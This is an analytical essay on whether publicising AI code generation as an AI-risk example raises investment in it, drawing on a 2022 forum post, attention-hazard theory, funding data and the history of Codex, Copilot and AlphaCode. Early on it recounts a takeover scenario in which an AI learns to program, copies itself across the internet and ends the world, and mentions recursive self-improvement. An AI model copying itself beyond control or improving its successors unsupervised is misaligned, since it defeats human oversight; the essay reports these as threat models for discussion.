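# Does publicising AI code generation raise investment in it?

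## The claim about code generation and what it means

Code generation is the writing of computer programs by artificial intelligence. It ranges from finishing a line a programmer has begun to completing a whole software project from a description in plain English. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learn to do this by training on existing programs as well as ordinary prose. People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI are particularly interested in code generation because AI systems are themselves software, so a system that writes software well could help build its successors.

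In April 2022, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned with AI safety write, recommended code generation as the best example for explaining the risks of AI. The author conceded that drawing attention to code generation might bring more money into it, but said the money would probably have come anyway.

### The post of April 2022

*Code Generation as an AI risk setting* (Not Relevant, 2022), a pseudonymous post, argues that the usual stories about AI taking over sound far-fetched. In one, a robot told to bake as many pies as possible learns to program, finds its own source code, copies itself across the internet and ends the world. Listeners doubt this because bakers and programmers are different people, so a machine that is both seems a long way off. A system built to write code avoids this objection, because it could plainly write code that copies itself, and human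 engineers already keep spare copies of their systems as a routine precaution.

Most of the eleven reasons in the post concern particular audiences. The general public already fears hackers and large technology companies. Programmers, whom the author most wanted to convince, know from daily work that software does unexpected things and that nobody can fully predict what a large program will do before running it. They also know how hard it is to specify what a program should do, which is a small version of the "alignment problem", the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Cybersecurity professionals in governments and companies would make useful allies. Other reasons are more technical. Many proposed safety methods involve checking programs, so the author wanted the groups working on safety and on code generation to overlap. The ability to produce whole software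 projects also seemed to the author necessary, and perhaps sufficient, for an AI takeover.

The author concedes that focusing on code generation may raise its public salience, meaning how readily it comes to people's attention, "and thus investment in it", but says this "seems likely to have happened anyway". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this sort of danger an attention hazard. Attention to code generation might also speed up AI generally, because code generation is the more obvious path to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved version does the same again. The author replies that AI already seems to be speeding up, "whether or not we discuss it".

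Not Relevant gave no evidence for either reply. It included no funding figures, no earlier case, and no account of who was investing or why. That is forgivable in a three-minute post about rhetoric, but it leaves both replies as guesses. The second is also weaker than it looks, because something already under way can still be sped up.

The sixteen comments under Not Relevant's post are about whether the example is persuasive. Michaël Trazzi already used it with friends in software, most of whom had heard of or tried tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant announced the year before. Lone Pine, a sceptic, found it much more persuasive than other scenarios but still wasn't convinced. AprilSR worried that people would come to think AI was safe as long as it didn't write code, and Daniel Kokotajlo thought a sufficiently charismatic chatbot might be enough to pass the point of no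 return. Nobody discussed investment. Esben Kran came closest, saying there was "currently more incentive" to create code-generation tools than chatbots. If that's right, it is a reason to expect investment even without publicity, though Kran was discussing which dangerous systems were likely to appear.

The warning's audience matters because programmers build and buy these tools, and security officials have some say over public budgets. A warning aimed at people with no hand in the industry could hardly affect its funding. It is unclear how far the argument reached programmers and security officials. A year later, Gros, Devanbu and Yu (2023), in *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers*, reviewed the academic literature and reported that discussions of AI safety were "not common" at software engineering venues. Their count doesn't cover companies or investors, but it suggests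 that the overlap Not Relevant hoped for had not yet developed in academic research.

### Who pays for code generation and who talks about it

Researchers often use the term more narrowly. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey by researchers at Beihang University, Alibaba, ByteDance and many other institutions, reserves "code generation" for turning a natural-language description into working source code. It treats completing partly written code, translating code and repairing faulty code as separate tasks. The wider sense suits a question about investment because commercial products combine these tasks and investors fund the combination.

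Investment here means capabilities investment, or money spent making AI systems more capable. Some of it comes from venture funds, which buy shares in young companies. Cognition, founded in 2023, sells Devin, a system that plans programming tasks, writes the code and tests it with little supervision. The Tech Portal's *AI coding startup Cognition secures $1Bn in funding at $26Bn valuation* (2026) reports that Lux Capital, General Catalyst and 8VC led a funding round of more than $1 billion, which Cognition meant to spend mainly on better models, infrastructure, customer experience and acquisitions.

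AI companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic also invest in code generation by funding their own coding tools. Outsiders can't easily tell how much they spend, because a company that trains one general model has no obvious way to say what share of the cost was for programming. AI companies also pay to hire people from coding startups, as Google did in 2025 when it took on several leaders of Windsurf in a hiring and licensing deal that The Tech Portal puts at several billion dollars. Cognition then bought the rest of Windsurf.

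Governments fund AI code generation through research programmes and also buy it. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026) lists the U.S. military among Cognition's clients. Such purchases are revenue rather than investment, but revenue helps attract investors.

The publicists are a more mixed group, made up of companies that advertise the coding systems they develop, programmers who tell colleagues about the systems they use, and a press that reports both praise and complaints. The Decoder, for example, repeats Cognition's figure that Devin writes 89 per cent of the company's own code, then quotes the developer George Hotz's description of AI agents as "the most costly mistakes" in the history of software development. Both remarks make code generation more salient, but people can have it constantly in mind without approving of it or knowing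 much about it.

Forecasters add publicity by publishing dates for when AI will do a programmer's job. People who warn of AI risk add to it too, and sometimes have second thoughts. Earlier that April, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) called on leaders of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, to raise a public alarm about AI. Its author withdrew the call within days. One commenter objected that a botched alarm would produce hasty, badly aimed government policy, which is a different harm from the one Not Relevant conceded.

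### More money, earlier money and moved money

Saying that investment would have "happened anyway" means comparing the actual world with one that nobody can observe. People who appraise public spending routinely make the same comparison. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's official guidance on the subject, calls the benchmark "business as usual", meaning the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead. Business as usual can still involve change. For code generation, it includes any growth in funding that would have occurred without the publicity, and the counterfactual effect of publicity is only the difference between that level of funding and the actual one.

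The answer depends on how much publicity we imagine removing. Deleting a single forum post with sixteen comments would surely have no measurable effect. Deleting every warning that uses code generation as its example would remove more, and deleting the companies' demonstrations and the press coverage as well would remove more still. Investment may have several causes, each sufficient on its own, in which case removing one would change little even if removing all of them would change a great deal. Not Relevant's reply therefore works better as a defence of one post than of the community-wide habit that the post recommended.

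Even with the comparison fixed, publicity could affect funding in several ways. Suppose that without publicity, investors would put $10 billion into code generation in one year and $20 billion in the next, and $40 billion a year into all other AI. If publicity raised the first year's figure for code generation to $13 billion, this could happen in the three ways shown in the table, which uses invented figures in billions of dollars.

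| | Code generation, year 1 | Code generation, year 2 | Other AI, year 1 | Other AI, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No publicity | 10 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 110 |
| More money | 13 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 113 |
| Same money, earlier | 13 | 17 | 40 | 40 | 110 |
| Money moved from other AI | 13 | 20 | 37 | 40 | 110 |

If publicity adds money, AI as a whole gets $3 billion that would otherwise have gone outside AI. If publicity brings money forward, investors spend in the first year what they would have spent in the second, and the two-year total does not change. If publicity moves money, code generation gains what some other kind of AI, such as image generation, loses. Someone who saw only the first column could not tell these cases apart. They would also need the following year's figures and the rest of the investors' spending, and would have to compare both with the hypothetical "no publicity"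 row.

The post's reply, that the investment would have happened anyway, fits some cases better than others. When the money only comes early, the reply is true by the end of the second year, but some of the research has started a year sooner, so the systems may arrive sooner and there may be less time to make them safe. Money moved to code generation from other AI work leaves total spending on AI unchanged, but it looks less harmless given Not Relevant's argument that code generation is the clearer path to self-improving systems. If the $3 billion had come out of drug research instead, it would be new money for AI and would belong in the second row.

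Marketing researchers have measured a similar split in the jump in sales during a shop's promotion. *Decomposing the Sales Promotion Bump with Store Data* (van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink, 2004) uses scanner data to separate purchases that shoppers switched from other brands, purchases they shifted from other weeks, and growth in the whole product category. Across four datasets, each part came to about a third of the jump on average. There is no reason to expect the same proportions in venture capital, but a manager who treated the entire jump as category growth would have overstated that growth about threefold, and anyone who treats a jump in AI funding as entirely new investment risks a similar error.

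### Why a rise after publicity proves little

Before dividing up the effect of publicity on investment, one has to establish that the effect exists. A rise in funding after the publicity is not enough to establish this, because progress in the technology can cause both. Suppose a company releases a model that fixes twice as many software faults as the last one. Reporters write about it, and venture investors who have tried the model themselves put money in. Funding rises in the weeks after the articles appear, but it would have risen just as much without them.

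*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports that success rates for code generation on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, rose from single digits to over 95 per cent. An improvement that large is newsworthy, and it also gives investors something to invest in.

Cognition's case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of attention from that of revenue growth. Later in 2026 the company raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion, three times its valuation in May. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cognition Valued at $78 Billion in New Round* reports that investors' interest had picked up after SpaceX announced that it could buy Cursor, a competitor, for $60 billion. Attention may have contributed to the higher valuation, but Cognition's run-rate revenue, a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, also grew quickly, from about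 $492 million in May to $900 million in September and more than $1.4 billion at the time of the new round.

Dividing valuation by run-rate revenue gives a multiple of about 53 in May and at most about 56 at the later round. The valuation therefore rose roughly in step with revenue, which leaves little of the rise for attention to explain. Attention could still have had an effect. The multiple might have fallen without the Cursor news, since a company that has nearly tripled its revenue in months may find it harder to do so again, and publicity may have brought in some of the customers who produced the revenue. Besides generating publicity, the SpaceX announcement gave investors evidence of what a rich buyer might pay for a company of this type, which they could reasonably act on.

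Funding can also cause publicity. The Tech Portal and The Decoder both wrote about Cognition because it had just raised money, so the number of news articles would rise with funding even if no investor read them. Comparing the dates of articles and funding announcements doesn't show whether publicity or investors' decisions came first, because investors negotiate before a company announces a round. Bloomberg reported on the talks for the $78 billion round before the announcement, so some of the coverage came after investors had begun to commit but before the public saw any deal. Isolating the effect of publicity would require a case in which attention jumped while the technology and its revenue stayed the same, or one in which some investors heard the news and otherwise similar investors did not.

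## The case that publicity raises investment

Clean comparisons of that kind are rare, but there are reasons to expect publicity to raise investment even without one. People who worry about AI usually have in mind Nick Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard, which is also the reason that Not Relevant answers best in their reply. The case is stronger when it relies on mechanisms that still work after everyone has heard of code generation.

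### Searching among too many possibilities

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Some of these hazards involve details that could be kept secret, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, but an attention hazard can arise without any secret being revealed. Bostrom imagines a country that talks a great deal about defending itself against viral attacks. Its enemy cannot investigate every way of doing harm, so it can use this talk as a sign that viruses deserve a closer look than conventional explosives. Bostrom thinks that repeating an idea can be harmful even when the idea is already public, because repetition makes it more salient.

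An investor has a similar search problem. Suppose a venture fund could put money into any of 200 uses of AI, from reading X-rays to writing advertisements, but has only enough staff to study ten a year. If it chose at random, it would have a 5 per cent chance of studying code generation this year. If it then had a 30 per cent chance of investing $20 million after studying it, its expected investment would be $300,000. If the partners hear so much about code generation that they are certain to study it, the expected investment rises to $6 million. The increase comes entirely from their choice of what to study. They have learned nothing about whether code generation works, so their chance of investing after studying it is still 30 per cent.

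Some of this money would be diverted from other uses of AI, or invested sooner than it otherwise would have been. The fund still studies only ten uses of AI a year, so code generation has displaced another that might have received the $20 million. A fund that worked through its list without repeats would also reach code generation eventually, though it might take twenty years. If a hundred funds each had an independent 5 per cent chance of studying code generation in a given year, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one would do so, and publicity would matter to the ninety-odd funds that had not.

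The comparison between investors and enemies is imperfect, because Bostrom's enemy wants to do harm and an investor wants profit. A warning helps an investor only if the dangerous thing is also valuable. That is plausible for code generation, and much more so than for nerve gas, because a system that could write a whole software project unaided would be worth a great deal to anyone who employs programmers.

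Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, points out in a guide to Bostrom's terms that an information hazard is only a risk of harm, which may never follow. The guide recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. The search argument gives a specific reason for code generation, but it doesn't establish whether publicity led anyone to invest.

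### Investors who already knew

The main reply is that pointing out an idea saves no work for someone who has already found it. If the fund in the example was going to study code generation anyway, publicity cannot raise the chance that it will, and the expected investment stays at $6 million.

By April 2022, plenty of people in software already knew about AI code generation. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the safety risks of software written by artificial intelligence* reports that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, completed over 70 per cent of the 164 problems in the HumanEval test. This was more than 40 percentage points better than other leading systems, including one from TabNine, a company that already provided automatic code completion. GitHub Copilot, a product built on Codex, was already in use before Not Relevant's post, as were TabNine's product and the HumanEval test. Esben Kran,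 commenting under the post, recalled thinking that Copilot was "already writing 20% of my code". An investor who specialised in software would very likely have noticed code generation by then, so for specialists the reply seems right.

The argument that investors already knew about AI code generation is less convincing for non-specialists. Much of the money in venture funds comes from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, whose managers don't routinely try out programming tools. Even specialists could know all about Copilot and TabNine, which helped a programmer who was already at work, without having seriously considered systems that produce entire software projects. *Not Relevant* was most concerned about these systems, and publicity about them could have directed some well-informed investors to something new.

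If attention hazard was important, investors with no background in software tools should have arrived after the publicity, while the specialists' spending continued much as before. Evidence that most of the money came from companies that already had coding products, or from funds that already owned shares in such companies, would count against the mechanism, because those investors had already found the field and publicity could not have shortened their search.

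Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can themselves draw attention to it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. This is a reason to avoid conspicuous secrecy, but it doesn't count against quietly choosing a different example when explaining AI risk.

### What a demonstration proves

People can know of an idea for years and still doubt that it will work. Bostrom observes that showing something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can make it more likely that someone else will try to build it and succeed. They may not need any technical details.

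Consider a company deciding whether to spend $50 million on a coding model that would be worth $400 million if it worked. The company puts the chance of success at 10 per cent, which makes the expected value $40 million, so it doesn't go ahead. Then a rival demonstrates a working model. The company now puts its own chance at 40 per cent, which raises the expected value to $160 million. Even if the rival's head start halves the model's value, the expected value is $80 million, which is still more than the cost.

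For Codex to have drawn in competitors by showing that such a model was possible, companies with the means to build one must have doubted that it was, and must have been able to build it without the first developer's secrets. Codex's lead over other systems was large enough to change some minds about what was possible. But those other systems show that some developers had needed no persuading. If most of the later competitors started work before they saw Codex, the demonstration would have done little to bring them in.

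A working demonstration is better evidence that code generation is possible than a warning about it. OpenAI's publicity included such a demonstration, which is a good reason to think it raised investment by other companies. Not Relevant's post described no new system and only remarked that code generation "does seem to be getting dramatically better", which anyone with access to Copilot could check. There is little reason to think the post raised investment in the same way, unless it reached someone who had missed the news. It is also hard to separate OpenAI's publicity from the product. Programmers must be able to try a programming tool for it to be useful, so OpenAI and GitHub could hardly have hidden the demonstration without withholding the tool itself.

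### Copying other investors

An investor who has heard of code generation and thinks it is possible may still be unsure whether it will make money. One way to decide is to see what other investors do.

Suppose a field is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each investor's private research gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The investors decide one after another, and each can see the earlier decisions. The first gets a favourable answer and invests, and so does the second. The third gets an unfavourable answer, but can infer that the first two got favourable ones. Two favourable answers and one unfavourable one make it 60 per cent likely that the field is good, so the third invests despite their own research. The fourth and all later investors are in the same position. If the field is bad, there is a 16 per cent chance that the first two investors both get the wrong answer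 and start this run of investment.

Economists call this an information cascade. It depends on publicity about funding rather than technology, because later investors have to learn about the earlier deals. If the first two investors had bought in because of excited press coverage rather than their own research, the third would have no way of knowing.

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) uses a model of herding to explain the internet boom of the late 1990s. The model allows venture capitalists and their investors to have different information and incentives. This is sensible, because a fund manager who stays out of a boom has to explain the decision to clients, while one who loses money alongside every other manager has less to explain.

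The history that Goldfarb and his colleagues describe is reasonably consistent with investors copying one another. Belief in a strategy called "Get Big Fast" was widespread, and investment rose and fell most sharply in the internet and information technology sectors. A company's survival was unrelated to whether it had private equity funding, which is surprising if the funds were good at choosing companies. Survival is a crude test of their skill, however, because a venture fund looks for a few enormous successes and may push companies to take risks that cause some of them to fail. Internet companies also survived at least as often as companies in other emerging industries, so investors who copied one another weren't necessarily funding bad companies. As the question in the paper's title suggests, a crowd of investors can leave a field with too few new companies as well as too many. If they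 all back the same few firms, copying affects which firms get money more than it affects total investment.

Investors also copy prices. A private company has no public share price, so a buyer may start from what someone recently paid for a similar company. If a coding company has run-rate revenue of $100 million and the last comparable deal was at 20 times revenue, the buyer will value it at about $2 billion, and selling a tenth of the company will raise $200 million. If a well-publicised deal then takes place at 30 times revenue, the same tenth will raise $300 million. SpaceX's announcement about Cursor is the kind of news that could have this effect. But the founders might prefer to sell only a fifteenth of the company and raise the original $200 million, in which case the higher valuation would not increase investment.

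Founders can also learn from one another's deals. *Do portfolio companies learn from their peers*, a 2025 working paper, examines whether start-ups learn from successful peers how to raise more venture capital, and notes that little is known about such influence among private firms. If start-ups do learn this way, each publicised round could help the next company improve its pitch.

Copying should matter most when investors can see one another's deals but have little else to go on. Investors can see large funding rounds in code generation because the press covers them. They had less other information in 2022 than they do now, when they can inspect substantial revenues. If each company's price followed its own revenue, whatever its competitors had just sold for, that would be evidence against copying. Cognition's valuation stayed at a nearly constant multiple of its revenue in 2026, which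 is mild evidence against it.

### People who follow the talk

Publicity might raise investment in code generation by drawing people into the field. Venture funds can invest only if someone has started a company, and the company can spend the money on research only if it can hire researchers. Programmers who keep hearing that code generation is the most powerful use of AI may decide to work on it, and some will start companies. Investors then have more proposals to choose from and fund more of them, and the funding announcements attract more programmers.

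The overlap that Not Relevant wanted between AI safety and code generation could lead people from safety into code generation or the reverse. A safety researcher who has spent two years studying coding models is well qualified for a job at a company that makes them. However, Kran, the only commenter who described changing career, switched into AI safety, and listed Copilot's progress among the most convincing arguments at the time. One person on an AI safety forum is not a fair sample of programmers.

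This mechanism raises total investment only if a shortage of people was limiting it. If investors had money ready but couldn't find enough good teams, new founders would put it to use. If there were already more good teams than the money could support, new founders would mostly take funding from existing ones. Google's deal for Windsurf's leaders suggests that experienced people were scarce by 2025, but publicity mainly attracts beginners, who need years to gain comparable experience.

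One test is whether programmers moved into the field before or after funding rose. Those who moved before may have helped cause the rise, while those who came afterwards were probably following the money. It would also count against the case if founders said that using the tools had won them over, since they would have used them without the articles and warnings.

### Promises that others must keep

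Another explanation, from sociologists, is that public statements about a technology's future change what other people feel obliged to do. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is a journal editorial on this approach. Several of its ideas go back to Harro van Lente's thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), whose central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Van Lente, one of the editorial's four writers, developed the idea further with Arie Rip.

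The process begins when someone promises that a technology will reach a certain level, often to attract money. Other people believe the promise and include it in their plans. Once enough plans include it, falling short counts as failure, so both the original promisers and their competitors have to spend money to avoid falling short. This spending was once optional, and it becomes necessary even though the technology itself has not changed. Van Lente illustrates this with the worldwide race for high-definition television.

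Moore's Law is a clearer case. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then research manager at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the complexity of computer chips was doubling at regular intervals and predicted that this would continue. A passage posted online under the names of Disco and van der Meulen (2009) attributes the accuracy of his prediction to people in industry, science and government, who judged their own and each other's progress against the predicted values and worked to reach them. The technical procedures for making chips cannot explain the regularity on their own.

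According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's work at Fairchild and Intel, Intel could keep up with the pace predicted by Moore's law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law heavily within the industry and helped establish national and international technology roadmaps. A supplier that believed the prediction had a reason to invest in new equipment early, because its customers would soon expect it. When the equipment arrived on time, Intel could make the predicted chips, which made the next prediction easier to believe.

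This is good evidence that Moore thought publicity would affect other companies' investment, but weaker evidence that he was right. Chip companies had strong commercial reasons to make smaller and cheaper components whatever anyone predicted, and nobody knows how fast they would have moved without a shared target. If the target did make them all move faster, it may not have given any of them an advantage. Bostrom describes a similar possibility in military research, where a leading country that introduces new weapons more quickly may only make its rivals follow more quickly.

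Code generation resembles the chip industry in that developers of coding models depend on other companies for chips and data centres, and those companies have to plan years ahead. Public forecasts of when AI will do a programmer's job could serve as targets, provided they are specific enough for a manager to plan around and missing them has consequences. If companies don't change their budgets when a well-known forecast moves by several years, the forecast is not working as a requirement. Many promises never become requirements. The Expectations Network's *About the network*, a page by a group of scholars in this field, calls expectations "fundamentally decisive" for new technologies but also says that early hype is often "vastly disproportionate" to what follows.

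Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter especially before a technology reaches the market, when nobody has yet shown that it is useful and investors have to keep paying for it. By April 2022 programmers could judge code completion for themselves, but the production of whole software projects was still at this early stage, so promises should have influenced investment in it the most.

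One part of Not Relevant's argument resembles the promises that these sociologists study, although warnings are not usually promises and nobody will lose their job if an AI takeover doesn't happen when predicted. Joly and Le Renard (2021) write that promises help make a new technology seem necessary, and the claim that investment in code generation would "have happened anyway" makes its growth seem necessary in much the same way. Investors who believe that others will invest regardless have a reason to invest early. Not Relevant's post was too obscure to spread that belief among investors, but founders who are trying to raise money have a strong reason to repeat it.

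## The case that the money would have come anyway

Not Relevant gave no evidence that investment in code generation would have come without publicity, but by April 2022 plenty was publicly available. That evidence supports the claim that the investment was overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient on its own. Publicity here means outside publicity, such as warnings, forum posts and press commentary, and excludes companies' demonstrations of their own products.

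### Code completion before Copilot

Programming tools have offered autocomplete since the 1990s. Microsoft's IntelliSense, which came with Visual Basic 5.0 in 1996, looked up the names that could come next in a program and suggested them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports that this design strictly limited what the tool could generate. Machine learning raised the limit a little from about 2018, when TabNine trained a simple statistical model on open-source code. Microsoft announced its own AI-assisted suggestions the same year, according to its *Visual Studio IntelliCode supports more languages and learns from your code*.

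Venture funds were already interested in AI coding tools. Kite, founded in 2014, offered a code-completion tool for the programming language Python. It raised $10 million in January 2019, which brought its total to $17 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI programming startup Kite raises $10M to make developers more productive* (2019). Its backers included founders of PayPal, Dropbox and Twitch, as well as GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, who invested his own money. Codota, an Israeli company that had bought TabNine, raised $12 million in April 2020. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, put Codota's total at over $16 million.

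AIwire's *Codota Raises $12M for AI-Driven Software Development* (2020) quotes Vinod Khosla, one of Codota's investors, as saying that the company could "double the productivity of developers and teams" within five years. Khosla's fund held shares in Codota, so his praise is weak evidence about the technology. But the fund had led Codota's seed round in 2017, five years before Not Relevant's post, so it evidently invested without any persuasion from LessWrong.

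Microsoft went further in May 2020, a year before most programmers had heard of Copilot. *IntelliCode Compose* (Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes a relative of the language model GPT-2, trained on 1.2 billion lines of code from more than 52,000 projects. It could suggest a whole line at a time, and Microsoft ran it as an online service for users of its programming software.

### Codex, Copilot and AlphaCode

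GitHub launched a limited preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). Copilot used OpenAI's model Codex to suggest whole lines or functions based on the code a programmer was working on. Friedman said that GitHub and OpenAI had worked on it for a year, that hundreds of developers inside the company used it every day, and that a paid product would follow if the preview went well (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021).

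In July, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) published OpenAI's own account of the model, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems they wrote by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub and might have seen the answers to existing problems. Codex had to write a short piece of Python from an English description, and its code had to pass an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

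Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems when it had one attempt at each. GPT-J, a freely available language model, solved 11.4 per cent, TabNine's largest free model 2.6 per cent, and GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, none. The better-known figure of over 70 per cent comes from giving Codex 100 attempts at each problem and counting a success if any of them worked. Chen and colleagues also reported that Codex's success rate fell by a factor of two or three with each extra step in a description, and they expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more problems than Codex did.

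In February 2022 DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google, announced AlphaCode, which tackled the much harder problems in programming contests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) report in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that it solved 34.2 per cent of problems it had not seen before, with up to ten submissions for each. In simulations of ten recent contests, each with more than 5,000 human entrants, it finished on average in the top 54.3 per cent, just below the middle.

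Later models do far better, but an investor in April 2022 could see from the results that AI code generation had gone from almost nothing to something useful in about two years. Several groups were also working on it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), which appeared the same month as AlphaCode, discusses CodeParrot, CodeT5, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Codex and a model from Google.

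### Who could see the value

Programmers are expensive, so saving even a little of their time is worth a lot. In July 2021 Tech Policy Press put the number of software developers in the United States at just under 5 million. If each cost an employer $100,000 a year, a figure assumed for illustration, together they would cost about $500 billion a year, and a tool that saved 2 per cent of that would be worth $10 billion a year. An investor could make this estimate without reading anything about AI risk.

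The sum overstates what a seller could collect. Chen and colleagues point out that developers also spend time talking to colleagues, writing designs and upgrading old systems, and that somebody has to review whatever the model writes. In November 2022 Kite's founder, Adam Smith, wrote in a farewell message that the company had reached 500,000 monthly users but that they "would not pay to use it". Their managers might have paid for something entirely new, but making programmers 18 per cent faster did not impress them enough.

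DevClass' *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth* says that companies such as Microsoft give programming tools away to promote their other products, which makes it hard for anyone else to charge. The size of the market therefore explains Microsoft's spending better than it explains a venture fund's, because Microsoft, unlike Kite, could profit from a tool that it sold cheaply or gave away.

The people who build AI systems are also unusually well placed to notice that code generation is useful, because they write code all day. A company that makes software for reading X-rays has to find radiologists to try it, whereas GitHub only had to ask its own staff. At OpenAI, researchers studying GPT-3 found that it could write simple programs although nobody had trained it specifically to do so, and they built Codex to see how far this would go. Friedman had invested in Kite more than two years before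 he launched Copilot. None of these people would have learned much from press coverage of the promise of AI programming.

Some companies also had private records of how programmers used such tools. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) describes GitHub's records from the Copilot preview, which showed how often users accepted a suggestion and whether the accepted code was still unchanged after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. GitHub also emailed a survey to 17,420 users. Outsiders did not have these measurements until the paper came out in May 2022, a month after Not Relevant's post, but GitHub could already consult them. Facebook had millions of examples of the suggestions its programmers had picked, according to *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning* (2021).

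An executive with records like these has little need of press coverage to judge whether the product works. But usage figures don't always encourage investment. Kite failed even though its figures showed that hundreds of thousands of people liked the product.

### Checking code by running it

Code generation also suits automated training, because a computer can check much of the work. Chen and colleagues show a sample problem from HumanEval in which the task is to write a function, a named piece of a program that takes an input and returns a result. The function should take a list of numbers and add up the odd numbers in even positions, counting the first position as zero. The problem includes three worked answers that can serve as tests. The table compares the correct answers with the results of two faulty programs.

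| Input | Correct answer | Faulty program A: adds every odd number | Faulty program B: adds every number in an even position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 7, 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| 30, 13, 24, 321 | 0 | 334 | 54 |

Program A fails every test. Program B passes two and fails the third, because it doesn't leave out the even numbers. A computer can run these tests in a fraction of a second, without a programmer reading either program.

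Codex got this problem right in 17 per cent of single attempts, so in 100 attempts it was almost certain to produce at least one correct program, which the tests could then pick out. On a harder sample problem it succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of attempts, but 100 independent attempts would still give it about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. Without automatic checking, somebody would have to read 100 programs to find a correct one. AlphaCode likewise generated many programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the examples in the question, and chose its submissions from the rest.

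Automatic checking also helped with training. Chen and colleagues assembled about 50,000 practice problems, most of them by recording the inputs and outputs of functions while open-source projects ran their tests. They then had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and dropped any it never solved, since those were probably unclear or too hard. Further training on correct solutions to the remaining problems raised its score on HumanEval from 28.8 to 37.7 per cent. The same researchers also trained a model to describe existing code in English, but they had no automatic way to check the results, so they graded 1,640 descriptions by hand.

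This means investors can buy progress by spending more on computing, without hiring proportionally more human graders. A company deciding between code generation and, say, a system for writing advertisements would have good reason to prefer code, however much the press wrote about either. This seems to me the best reason to expect the investment anyway, because it explains why money would go to code generation rather than to another use of AI with a large market.

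A wrong program can pass if its tests are not thorough enough. With only the first two tests in the table, program B would have counted as correct. Li and colleagues found that in existing sets of contest problems, 30 to 60 per cent of the programs that passed were wrong, and they had to generate many additional tests to bring this down to 4 per cent. Whole software projects are harder to test, because somebody must first decide exactly what the program should do. Not Relevant's own post describes how difficult that is for large projects. So in 2022 automatic checking was a strong reason to invest in systems that write short programs, but a weaker reason to invest in systems that write whole projects, which worried Not Relevant most.

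### As much and as soon

These four reasons make up a single good commercial case, rather than four causes that would each have been enough. A large market is no use without a product that works, and usage data come only after somebody has built one. If the investment was overdetermined, it was because several companies could have acted on that case, so the field didn't depend on any one of them.

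There is some evidence for this, though less than the list of models suggests. Microsoft owns GitHub, so IntelliCode Compose and Copilot were not fully independent. AlphaCode seems to have been a separate effort, but DeepMind took its copy of GitHub's public code on 14 July 2021, two weeks after Copilot's launch. The project may already have been under way by then. If Copilot prompted it instead, AlphaCode is an example of a demonstration attracting a competitor.

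Publicity can raise investment even in a field that already has several willing backers. Suppose five companies could each invest $100 million in code generation, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of doing so without publicity. The chance that at least one invests is about 99 per cent. If publicity raises each company's chance to 70 per cent, that figure hardly changes, but the expected total rises from $300 million to $350 million. Someone would almost certainly have funded the field anyway, but publicity would still account for a seventh of the expected money.

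Kite's history gives reason to doubt that the full amount would have come anyway. Smith wrote in Kite's farewell that a tool that could write code reliably might cost over $100 million to build, and that "nobody has tried that quite yet". By April 2020 Kite and Codota had raised about $33 million between them, a third of his estimate. Smith had a motive to blame the state of the technology for his company's failure, and he could not see what OpenAI or DeepMind was spending. Still, programmers' high wages throughout those years did not by themselves attract investment on the scale he thought necessary.

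The usual reply is that the technology wasn't ready earlier, and the timing of Codex supports this. GPT-3, whose crude programs encouraged OpenAI to build Codex, dates from 2020. OpenAI collected the code to train Codex in May of that year, and by Friedman's account work on GitHub Copilot began at about the same time. The companies best placed to see that the idea worked started spending almost at once, so there was very little time for outside publicity to speed them up. Investment in generating short programs would therefore probably have come about as soon without publicity. Whether it would have been as large is harder to judge because neither company published its budget. Generating whole software projects was still unproven in April 2022, so whether publicity would bring investment in it sooner remained an open question.

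### What would prove it wrong

People can say "it would have happened anyway" about almost anything. A factory owner can say it about dumping waste into a river that other factories already pollute. An engineer can say it about joining a coding company that would otherwise hire someone else, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later applied a similar replaceability argument to ChatGPT. Each person may be right about their own contribution, but the combined harm can still grow.

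The claim is also hard to refute and predicts little, because its defenders can explain fast investment by saying the value was obvious and slow investment by saying the technology wasn't ready. Smith gave the latter explanation for Kite's failure, and he may well have been right.

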